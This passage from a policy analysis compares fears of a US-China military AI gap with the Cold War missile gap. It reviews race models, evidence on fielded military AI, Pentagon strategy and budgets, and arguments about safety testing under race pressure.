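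The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is much weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered a player's chance of playing Unsafe, for example from 50 percent to about 43 percent. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. One likely reason is that people who keep playing Unsafe tend to get ahead.

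The players' screens also showed both players' true progress, earlier choices, earnings and accumulated risk. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a rival whose progress they can see in a very decisive race. It provides no evidence on whether uncertainty or a false belief would make them behave worse.

### When progress shows only after a delay

A rival's progress often becomes visible only after a delay, a case between full secrecy and full disclosure. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model of two companies developing the same dangerous technology. Each company can change its development speed at any time, from 0 up to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end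 their profits.

The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. In the basic version of the model, each sees the other's progress immediately. If the risk of disaster is low, the companies cannot keep pacing together, because either would do better by racing. If the risk is high, it no longer makes sense for a company to race regardless of what its rival does. At intermediate levels of risk, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the lasting outcome can be either both companies racing or both pacing.

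Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, a fixed time during which a company's new technology stays hidden and does not yet affect profits or risk. A company that secretly speeds up can now build a lead before its rival reacts. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed, a company that races for one unit of time before anyone notices gains a lead of half a unit, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on. A longer lag therefore weakens the threat of retaliation.

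When risk is low, pacing cannot last, however short the lag. When risk is intermediate, it can last only if the lag is below a critical length, and when risk is high, it can last at any lag. The critical length rises steeply with risk. The following figures assume a constant risk of disaster whenever technology is ahead of safety, safety research at half speed, and growth and discount rates from one of the paper's examples. A unit of time is how long a company at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. At a risk of 0.5 per unit of time, pacing cannot last at any lag. At 0.75 it can last with a lag of up to 0.27 units, at 0.9 with a lag of up to 0.61, and at 1 or above with any lag. Even when pacing can last, the companies may still end up racing, whatever the lag.

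Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator. This seems to conflict with the finding that disclosure leads close rivals to take more risks, since their two companies begin exactly level. The results differ because states in the earlier model choose a safety level only once, so a state that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. The two companies choose repeatedly, which lets each respond to the other's restraint with its own. Disclosure is more likely to help rivals who expect to keep observing each other than rivals near the end of the race.

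Even in a continuing race, faster news can do harm if trust is low. But slow news can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each company can choose when to stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, both companies can keep racing until disaster, because a company that stops falls behind while its rival races on unaware. In one example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

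They then suppose that a company fears its rival may be a reckless type that never stops. In their example, with the odds at about 1 to 11 that the rival is reasonable, both companies may still stop together when news about the other takes about three units of time to arrive on average. If the delay falls below 2.3 units, they no longer can, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and both race until disaster. One company can risk stopping first only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, though a large one would help.

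In the first of these two models, the lag delays both information about a company's hidden technology and the technology's effects. The technology earns nothing and endangers nobody until it appears, so the results do not cover a secret capability that is already useful or dangerous.

### Firms and volunteers as stand-ins for states

Fudenberg and Koh describe their players as profit-making firms and add that the results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. In their models, a firm that falls behind still earns something, so disaster is always the worst outcome. But a government may regard a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, which is what high enmity means in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The risk of disaster would restrain such a government much less.

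States can also spy, sabotage a programme, go to war or sign a treaty, which the players in these models cannot. Races often involve more than two states, and a government is not a single player, as the American agencies' competing missile forecasts show. The models are most useful for showing which assumptions produce which result, and their numbers describe hypothetical races and are not forecasts.

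Volunteers who play for twenty minutes and a few pounds resemble governments even less. In the experiment, only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas in the formal models a disaster harms both sides. Players who took risks endangered only their own earnings, so the results do not show how people would act if their risks also endangered a rival.

AI systems are not yet good substitutes for the volunteers. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving it the correct arithmetic could change its later choices. The models also differed in how they responded to a rival's moves and to being behind, so the results depend heavily on which model a researcher picks.

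The experiment would need only a small change to test a perceived gap directly. Researchers could make the rival appear further ahead than it is to some players, and compare their choices with those of players who see the rival's actual progress.

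## How much can one state see of another's military AI?

Software that picks out targets is much harder to find or rule out than a missile site. An American analyst who found a Soviet ICBM site in 1961 learned roughly how many missiles it could launch, and one who searched a likely stretch of railway and found nothing could rule out a site there. Targeting software runs on servers in an ordinary building, and a new version can make it much better or worse overnight without changing anything a satellite can photograph. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

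| | ICBM site, 1961 | AI-enabled targeting system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a satellite sees | Launch pads, a rail line, support buildings | A headquarters, perhaps a data centre |
| What an outsider can count | Launchers | Servers, if the outsider can find them, and contracts, if they are public |
| What the count tells | How many missiles the site can fire in a first salvo | How much equipment the force has bought, but little about what it can do |
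| What an upgrade looks like | Months of construction | Often nothing |
| What an unsuccessful search shows | There is probably no site there | Very little |

A search like the one that disproved the missile gap would not work for targeting software, because there is nowhere it has to be.

An outsider would learn less from even a perfect count of a state's military AI systems than from a count of its missile launchers. Ten R-7 launchers were about ten times the threat of one, but the value of targeting software depends on the data it receives and the officers who use it. The software is also worth little to a force with few weapons to fire at the targets it finds.

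Drones are a partial exception, since an outsider can count the aircraft. But a photograph doesn't show whether a drone chooses its own target or a pilot steers it by radio. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of Chinese military writing, notes that people still fly most of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine by hand.

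### Easy to fake, costly to imitate

Around 2020 Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, argued that a state might gain as much from appearing to have advanced AI as from having it. Her essay appears in *Policy Roundtable*, a collection on AI and international security by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues.

Faking a military AI capability is easy, Cummings argued, because people watching a demonstration have trouble telling whether software or a hidden team is doing the work. Companies have already exploited this by having people pose as chatbots that schedule meetings and using call-centre staff in place of transcription software. A rival's analysts would also struggle to check the claim, because they cannot observe software the way they can observe a navy's ships at sea and in foreign ports. If they believe it, their government may spend heavily to match a capability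 that nobody has. Cummings compared this to China's use of balloons that imitate incoming warheads and draw off scarce interceptors. She wanted governments to learn to spot inflated claims before spending money to counter them.

Khrushchev bluffed in much the same way about missiles until satellites exposed him. Cummings gives no example of a state bluffing about military AI. She asks whether hype and well-placed demonstrations had made China look further ahead than it was, but leaves the question open. She also says little about the risks to the bluffer. A rival may build the real capability in response, and the bluff fails as soon as a war starts.

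Part of her case is out of date. She thought AI too brittle for most military work, and pointed to software that mistook school buses and fire engines seen from odd angles for punching bags, parachutes and bobsleds. Very few military systems in use at the time relied on AI. AI is now far more capable, and American forces have used it in a war. States therefore have less need to fake AI capabilities, but false claims are also harder to dismiss. In 2020 an analyst could doubt a state's boast that its software drew up long target lists, because nobody was known to have such software. The same boast is plausible today, even from a state that has trained no one to use it.

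### Model scores and chips

Public test scores show how good a country's best AI models are, and therefore what its companies could offer its armed forces. American experts think China's most advanced models are perhaps six months or less behind those of the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

Outsiders easily read too much into such scores. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, which it said rivalled OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. According to Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, the release upset a common view among analysts of military AI that China was several years behind. DeepSeek said it had spent only $6 million and used 2,000 chips, but the $6 million excluded chip purchases, data centres and researchers' salaries. The release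 was also evidence about a commercial product. It gave the Chinese military a better model to try out but did not immediately change what any unit could do.

A lead in AI models may not stay with the country that built them. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that a US lead in models does not guarantee a lead in using them.

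Chips and the data centres that house them are the closest thing in AI to a missile launcher, because they are physical objects, training the best models takes a great many of them, and large data centres are hard to hide. China is probably years behind in making the most advanced chips. But most chips are used for civilian work, and satellite images don't show which ones serve the military. Trade figures may also miss some chips. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Pentagon's latest report on Chinese military power found that American restrictions had constrained China's AI industry, but that smugglers had probably supplied American chips to companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei.

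A chip shortage also limits an army less than it limits an AI company. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a headquarters could use a good model even if the company that made it were short of chips to train the next one.

### What the United States has fielded

The best evidence that a force has a capability is its use in war. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, American commanders used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the system generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the pace of operations was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

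This was a fielded capability by any definition, but it had taken a long time. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind it, was already under way when Erik Lin-Greenberg described it in the 2020 roundtable as an effort to sort the huge volume of video from reconnaissance drones.

The published figures measure speed. They don't show how many of the proposed targets were correct, how many of them officers rejected, or how many of them planners would have found without the software. The comparison with 2003 also reflects everything else that changed in 23 years. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, while Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that gives a later rate of 5,000 targets in a single day. If that is right, the software can propose targets about 15 times as fast as American forces struck them in Iran, so making it even faster might add little.

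One command's success is also weak evidence about the rest of the armed forces. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and by mid-August it had made no statement about their progress. Kane and Chaudhry think that without more investment in people and infrastructure, AI will stay in the few offices that adopted it early. They are arguing for that investment, so they have a reason to stress the shortcomings, but the Pentagon itself set the deadline it missed.

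Official statements can make adoption look much faster than it is. According to ChinaTechNews, a Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days may be enough to put a model on a network, but hardly enough to find out where it fails or to train a headquarters to work with it. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight. Outsiders could learn from this which products units were allowed to use, but not which ones they were using.

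A military can also lose access to AI models it already uses. In mid-July, during a dispute over limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models, the Air Force sent contractors a letter telling them to remove the company's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could ignore the order for now. A foreign analyst who had read only the letter would have badly underestimated how much American agencies still relied on Anthropic, because the National Security Agency kept using its models throughout.

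### What China has fielded

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so nobody can judge its military AI by its performance in combat. Outsiders rely heavily on documents, and the largest public collection consists of requests for bids. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Some were surprisingly specific, such as one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many were for better ways to find ships and submarines.

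The requests show what the military wanted to buy. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests produced anything that worked or that the military adopted. If one request in ten led to a system that a unit now uses, there would be about 900 such systems, and if one in a hundred did, about 90. Those figures differ by a factor of ten, whereas the top of the American estimate of Soviet launchers in September 1961 was only two and a half times the bottom.

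The total of 9,000 also depends on a broad definition of AI, which covers virtual-reality equipment, data collection and hardware that might run AI software. Probasco and colleagues also included some cyber-system requests that never mentioned AI but involved collecting large amounts of data.

A signed contract is closer to a fielded capability than a request is. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI to the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts. An earlier CSET study found 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 purchase records from 2020. Comparing those 343 contracts with the 9,000 requests is weak evidence of growth in Chinese military AI, because contracts and requests are different measures and the requests cover two years instead of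 one.

News reports can also blur the distinction between seeking a capability and having it. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the Chinese military was using commercial AI models in cyber training. They also cited purchase records for a command system, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Those records show that the military was looking for servers able to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not that any commander has the system.

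Chinese officers and military researchers also write a good deal about AI. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles and news items published between January 2024 and July 2025. They found reports from several regions that units were using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. But they found only conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up combat decisions or to make groups of machines work together.

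The Chinese authors openly complain that there is too little real combat data to train AI on, especially for air combat and underwater operations, and that many officers do not understand AI well enough to use it. Some worry that an enemy could feed false signals to an AI system, or that commanders who rely on one will stop looking for other explanations. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes similar complaints, drawing on articles from 2020 to 2022. In one of these, experts from a naval academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper.

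This literature is useful because its authors mostly write for one another, but it gives an incomplete picture. The most advanced work is presumably secret, censors can remove embarrassing articles, and researchers who want funding have a reason to describe problems as serious. Finding no published example of AI speeding up combat decisions is therefore only weak evidence that the Chinese military has none.

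At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the Chinese military showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets designed to fly alongside piloted ones, according to QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). The parade proved that the vehicles existed, as the 1955 Moscow air display did for the Bison, but it couldn't show how much they could do without human help. State media had promised a "high degree of intelligentization", the Chinese term for bringing AI into the armed forces. The *People's Daily* gave the uncrewed weapons as one example, but its other two were the use of simulations to rehearse the parade and the use of AI to register and monitor equipment.

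Exercises and routine patrols reveal more, because foreign crews can watch Chinese units at work. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the Chinese military is ready for battle, draws on accounts from personnel who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. They included Americans, Australians, Indians, Japanese, Filipinos and Taiwanese, among others. Such witnesses can judge how well a crew handles its ship, but they can't see whether software suggested the captain's plan.

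According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) found that China had been catching up with the United States in generative AI, which produces text, images and code. That is a judgment about technology, and even if China caught up in models, its military units could still be years from using them well.

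Some Chinese reforms will take years to show results. In 2024 China set up an Information Support Force to run the military's networks, and in 2025 it gave the force its own university to train technical officers in subjects such as big data. The university's graduates will need time to reach units and gain experience.

Public evidence shows that the United States has used AI to choose targets in a large war and that China probably uses it for supplies and training. It does not show how far AI has spread through the rest of the American forces or what China could do in combat.

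### Why each side may think the other is faster

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes a three-stage cycle that people's trust in a new technology often follows. At first, users think the technology works better than it does, and may stop checking for its mistakes. Their trust then falls, often after accidents, even as the technology improves, until they underestimate it. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

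His example of too little trust is from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that already worked well. He acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved so steadily that they skipped the early hype.

Horowitz describes people who use a technology, and his main concern is the risk of nuclear war, but the cycle might also affect how rivals see each other. An army discovers the faults in its own software by using it but seldom hears about the faults in its rival's. It may therefore lose some faith in its own AI while still believing the rival's announcements. If this happens on both sides, each will tend to think the other is adopting AI faster. An army that distrusts its own AI could also make the opposite mistake and assume its rival's is just as bad.

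There is some evidence that each side worries about the other. Most of the Chinese defence experts Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials and industry leaders feared that China would overtake them. Researchers at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy". Bresnick thinks this may be overstated. The American military often faced the same obstacles the Chinese experts listed, such as insecure networks and untrustworthy software.

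Bresnick's sample probably makes Chinese experts look more pessimistic than they were. He had 130 articles on military AI and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Because open criticism of the military can damage a career in China, he also treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the author thought China needed to improve in it. That inference is sensible, but people also recommend improving things that already work.

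The articles were all published before 2023, and newer evidence is thinner. Wang and colleagues write that the Chinese military sees AI as a chance to leapfrog the United States, which implies that it still thinks it is behind. In August 2026 Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said Chinese officials seemed interested in arms control for AI because they "realize there is a gap in capability that may play to our strengths". But he is an American describing Chinese opinion, and he did not say whether the gap was in models or in fielded systems.

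These beliefs could both be right, since the United States can be ahead while China catches up. To show that each side overestimates the other, someone would have to compare its beliefs with the rival's actual progress, which outsiders cannot measure well.

There is even less evidence about how fast each side thinks the other adopts AI. Probasco and colleagues cite China's deadlines of three to six months as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its purchasing. The Decoder reports that CSET researchers see slow American procurement as a weakness, although they think the United States still leads in computing power and operational experience. A Chinese analyst could cite the Pentagon's four-day integration of Gemini to make the opposite case. Both figures cover the time a military takes to obtain software but not the time its units need to learn to use it.

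### More visible than Soviet missiles in 1958?

In 1958 American analysts had to judge the Soviet missile force mainly from its test flights. They had no Soviet purchase records or published complaints from Soviet missile officers, and they could not test an R-7 missile themselves. People who study Chinese military AI today have purchase records, published complaints from Chinese officers, and the names of hundreds of suppliers. They can also download some of the models that the Chinese military wants to run and test them on their own computers.

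Chinese analysts can see even more of American military AI. They can study a 38-day air campaign, the Pentagon's strike totals, and a public quarrel between the Pentagon and one of its main AI suppliers. Their belief that the United States is ahead therefore rests on better evidence than American fears about China do.

Outsiders can see a good deal of the technology behind military AI and of what armed forces want to buy, but much less of what units can do with it. An analyst who concludes from a good Chinese model and a request for servers that Chinese commanders can fight with them would repeat the mistake of the missile gap, when analysts took successful tests as a sign of deployment.

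American knowledge of Soviet missiles improved quickly once Corona was working, and the Soviets could do little to stop it. Much of the public evidence about Chinese military AI, by contrast, depends on China's willingness to publish it. The military posts its requests openly partly to attract companies that have never worked with it, and it can stop whenever it decides the extra bidders are not worth the publicity. The requests that Probasco and colleagues collected are no longer online.

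## Are claims of an AI gap shaping military decisions?

At a Breitbart event in Washington in August 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that the United States would endanger its military and economic superiority if it did not lead in AI. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported his remarks under the headline *China May Overtake the US in the AI Technology Race* (2026), which left out the "if". Michael gave no measure of how close China was in the remarks that the agency quoted.

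People use "AI gap" to mean at least three things. A gap in models is a difference between the best AI models that two countries' companies can build. A gap in fielded systems is a difference in what trained units can use. A gap in adoption speed is a difference in how long each country's forces take to turn a new model into a fielded capability. The United States could lead in models and still fall behind in the field if its forces adopted them slowly enough.

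### What officials and companies claim

Officials who talk about AI models mostly say that the United States has a short lead. In October, Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He added that the push to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety. In March, the US intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments could have useful talks about AI "because we are in the lead". Americans who believed in the missile gap made the stronger claim that the Soviets were ahead or soon would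 be.

Claims that China already leads in military AI tend to have the weakest support. An opinion article in the Air Force Times (2024) called for more funding and said China was "already ahead" in many respects, but its example was the size of China's navy and shipyards. An article in the Daily Caller (2025) said China was winning in the new platforms of the AI era, and named the owner of TikTok and two online retailers. These examples don't measure military AI. A narrower claim about drone swarms is more plausible. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may have passed the United States in AI for these swarms, although its headline describes China as behind overall.

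Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that the American military was unprepared while other countries rapidly adopted AI. The Washington Examiner's report on the warning, *AI and military leaders raise alarm bells on China's growing dominance*, says that China was researching AI to guide missiles and identify targets. Such research may be years away from a fielded capability.

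An article in The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would have to pass a bill first. But it also dismisses the American lead in models as almost meaningless for war, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The Chinese armed forces presumably need years too. The best evidence for Chinese speed is still the short deadlines that Probasco and colleagues found in the Chinese military's requests for bids, but those requests are mostly for prototypes.

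Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon have made some of the boldest claims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Spending doesn't measure any of the three gaps, since a country can spend a great deal and field little. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The contract gave Wang a reason to exaggerate, as the Air Force had in 1960, but it doesn't show that he was wrong or that his warnings won it.

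### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from about two months to nine. The Cipher Brief reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model, and that the research group Epoch AI puts the gap closer to seven. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* put it at six to nine months. Another article in The Cipher Brief says it has shrunk from over a year to two or three months. All of these estimates place the United States ahead, whereas in 1960 American intelligence agencies were wrong about which country led in ICBMs.

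These figures mostly compare models that companies have released. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, a security company, points out that China also has models that outsiders cannot test, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. American companies also hold back models, which adds to the uncertainty.

The length of the gap matters because it affects how long a military can spend testing new models. Suppose the best Chinese model is always as good as the best American one was six months earlier, and Chinese units can use it on the day of its release. American units would still have the better model if they took up to six months to adopt each new one. If the gap were two months, they would have only two months. Any Chinese delay in adopting models would add to that time. The calculation leaves out data, training and weapons, which may matter more than the model, but it shows how underestimating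 the gap could lead a military to test too little.

Chinese models stay close to American ones partly through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, American export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power, and distillation is one way around the shortage. CNAS researchers Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum describe campaigns to extract the abilities of American models without permission.

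Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the logic of the public models those systems use. That would shrink an American advantage in models. The advantage in fielded systems would shrink more slowly, because adversaries would still lack the Pentagon's operational data and officers who had practised with the model.

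Distillation also keeps the copier behind, as the Stanford speaker noted, because the copier needs a better model to copy. The short gap is therefore weaker evidence of what Chinese companies could do alone. If American companies managed to block distillation, the gap would probably widen, though it is hard to say by how much.

### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He used "AI arms race" once, in a passage about building systems from parts the department can replace quickly.

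Hegseth said American forces had a lead in integrating AI that began during Trump's first term, and he told them to build on it. He attributed the race to the pace of innovation in American companies. He referred several times to adversaries but never named China, and he gave no estimate of what any rival had fielded.

Hegseth's main orders concern speed. The department must deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release and treat this as a primary criterion when buying them. Officials must report each month on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, but he ordered no comparable monthly figure for errors or accidents. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems will have their funding reviewed.

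Hegseth also asked the department to accept more risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law.

The order on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth told the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes testing and certification, which could mean making tests easier to carry out. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he counted testing among the obstacles.

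The 30-day deadline seems to be based on the pace of the American AI industry rather than an estimate of China's progress. If Chinese models trail by six months, American forces could test each new model for several months and still have the better one. At the launch, Michael said the department would match the velocity of "America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

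Some of the orders have little to do with any rival. Hegseth barred models with what he called ideological "tuning" and required contracts to allow the department "any lawful use" of a model. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic later broke down because the company would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

The memorandum also refers to a classified annex on special initiatives, which may discuss Chinese systems. The public text therefore cannot show what Hegseth believed about China, only that he did not base his public argument on China being ahead.

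### Does the spending amount to an arms race?

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning against a global AI arms race. Officials later used the phrase "arms race" to argue for more investment. Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that no such race was under way. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that states were spending far too little on its military uses for this to be an arms race.

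Scharre took his test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, driven by the rivalry rather than by domestic causes. Military budgets normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in arms races by more than 10 percent and sometimes by 20 to 25. Scharre cited an estimate that military AI research made up about 0.7 percent of the American defence budget in 2020. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share was roughly 1 percent, and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition".

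The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, which was $445 billion, or 44 percent, more than the year before, according to MeriTalk. That is far above Wallace's threshold. But $350 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, a special procedure in Congress (DefenseScoop, 2026). Without that money, the increase would be about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation.

The largest request related to AI was $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and tests drones and the software to coordinate them. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the group received $225.9 million the year before. The increase appears to be the largest in a single year for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The table compares the request with earlier figures for military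 AI.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | AI research and development, by an outside estimate | $5 billion | Scharre |
| 2021 | The Pentagon's AI budget request | About $0.8 billion | Transformer |
| 2024 | The Pentagon's AI budget request | $1.8 billion | Transformer |
| 2025 | Request for AI research and advanced command systems | $3.2 billion | Washington Examiner |
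| 2027 | Request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Breaking Defense |

These figures are not comparable. The first two are a year apart and differ by a factor of six, almost certainly because they count different things. The last is 3.6 percent of the 2027 request, about five times AI's estimated share in 2020, but most of it is for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", so it includes ordinary aircraft and the work of supplying forces under attack. It also leaves out AI software that the rest of the department buys. Only $1 billion of the 2027 figure was in the regular budget.

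Drones also account for little of the overall growth. The Pentagon asked for more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three times the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov. That is about $50 billion more, or a ninth of the total increase. Military spending may now be growing at an abnormal rate, which makes Scharre's argument weaker than it was in 2021, but AI is not the main reason for the growth.

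Wallace's definition also requires the rival's spending to surge, and rivalry to be the cause. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, justified the request by saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". He could have concluded that from the war in Ukraine without having a view on China's progress. MeriTalk, describing a proposed defence fund, quotes a budget document that does mention near-peer competitors, but alongside rogue states and non-state groups.

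Scharre warned that even without an arms race, the perception of one could lead states to cut testing of military AI. His example of rushed testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline. An AI programme could likewise cut its testing for reasons unrelated to China.

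### Chinese fears of an American lead

Chinese writing about American military AI offers the clearest comparison with the missile gap. Researchers at CSET studied 58 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. They found that these writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investments and forces. The researchers compared this to Cold War fears of a missile gap. The Chinese writers worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences or leave it less time to respond to an attack, and they often cited the gap as a reason to speed up Chinese research.

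CSET measured the overestimate against public reporting, which leaves out secret American programmes, so the Chinese authors may have been less wrong than they appear. Some of them also stood to gain from larger research budgets. Their articles predate American forces' use of AI in the air campaign against Iran.

A later study of Chinese scholarly writing, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), found that Chinese strategists use the United States as both a benchmark and a model. American success has become a main source of anxiety for them and, the study concludes, has accelerated China's AI plans. The strategists write more about catching up than about overtaking. On a Lawfare podcast, Bresnick said people in China also worry that the gap may be widening.

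These sources are experts' articles, not military orders. A Chinese researcher who cites an American lead may influence a military budget, but the articles don't show whether any budget grew as a result. According to Transformer, China's main civilian AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that many American companies are trying to build.

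### A new missile gap, or a close rival?

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) rejects the argument that China would win the AI race if the United States paced its own development, saying the argument misreads China's capabilities. Retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan has also compared fears of an AI gap with the bomber and missile gaps. In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a CNAS podcast discussion, he disputes the idea of an AI arms race.

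The comparison with the missile gap fits claims about Chinese forces better than claims about Chinese AI models. The CIA had forecast that the Soviets would have 150 ICBM launchers in the field, but they had four. Outsiders can test some of the Chinese models, and the evidence on these models doesn't suggest an error that large.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) focus less on China's progress than on how people use it in arguments. They say that AI companies and AI safety organisations cite a "purported" arms race to justify replacing established safety engineering with vaguer and weaker standards. They contrast this with the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, during which Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, recommended keeping the risk from nuclear power below about 100 deaths a year per million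 people.

Starr's example shows that people can set strict limits on risk during a real arms race, so even an accurate warning about China would not by itself justify lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West add that unreliable AI could leave American forces worse off against China, because an enemy could exploit the AI's weaknesses.

Hegseth's memorandum, which came after Khlaaf and Myers West's paper, supports part of their argument. In it, he invokes a race and then asks officials to accept more risk. But Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame technologists for taking decisions about risk away from public institutions. Here a cabinet secretary made the decision, and the company that objected wanted more limits on military use, so vendors' interests do not explain that part of the policy very well.

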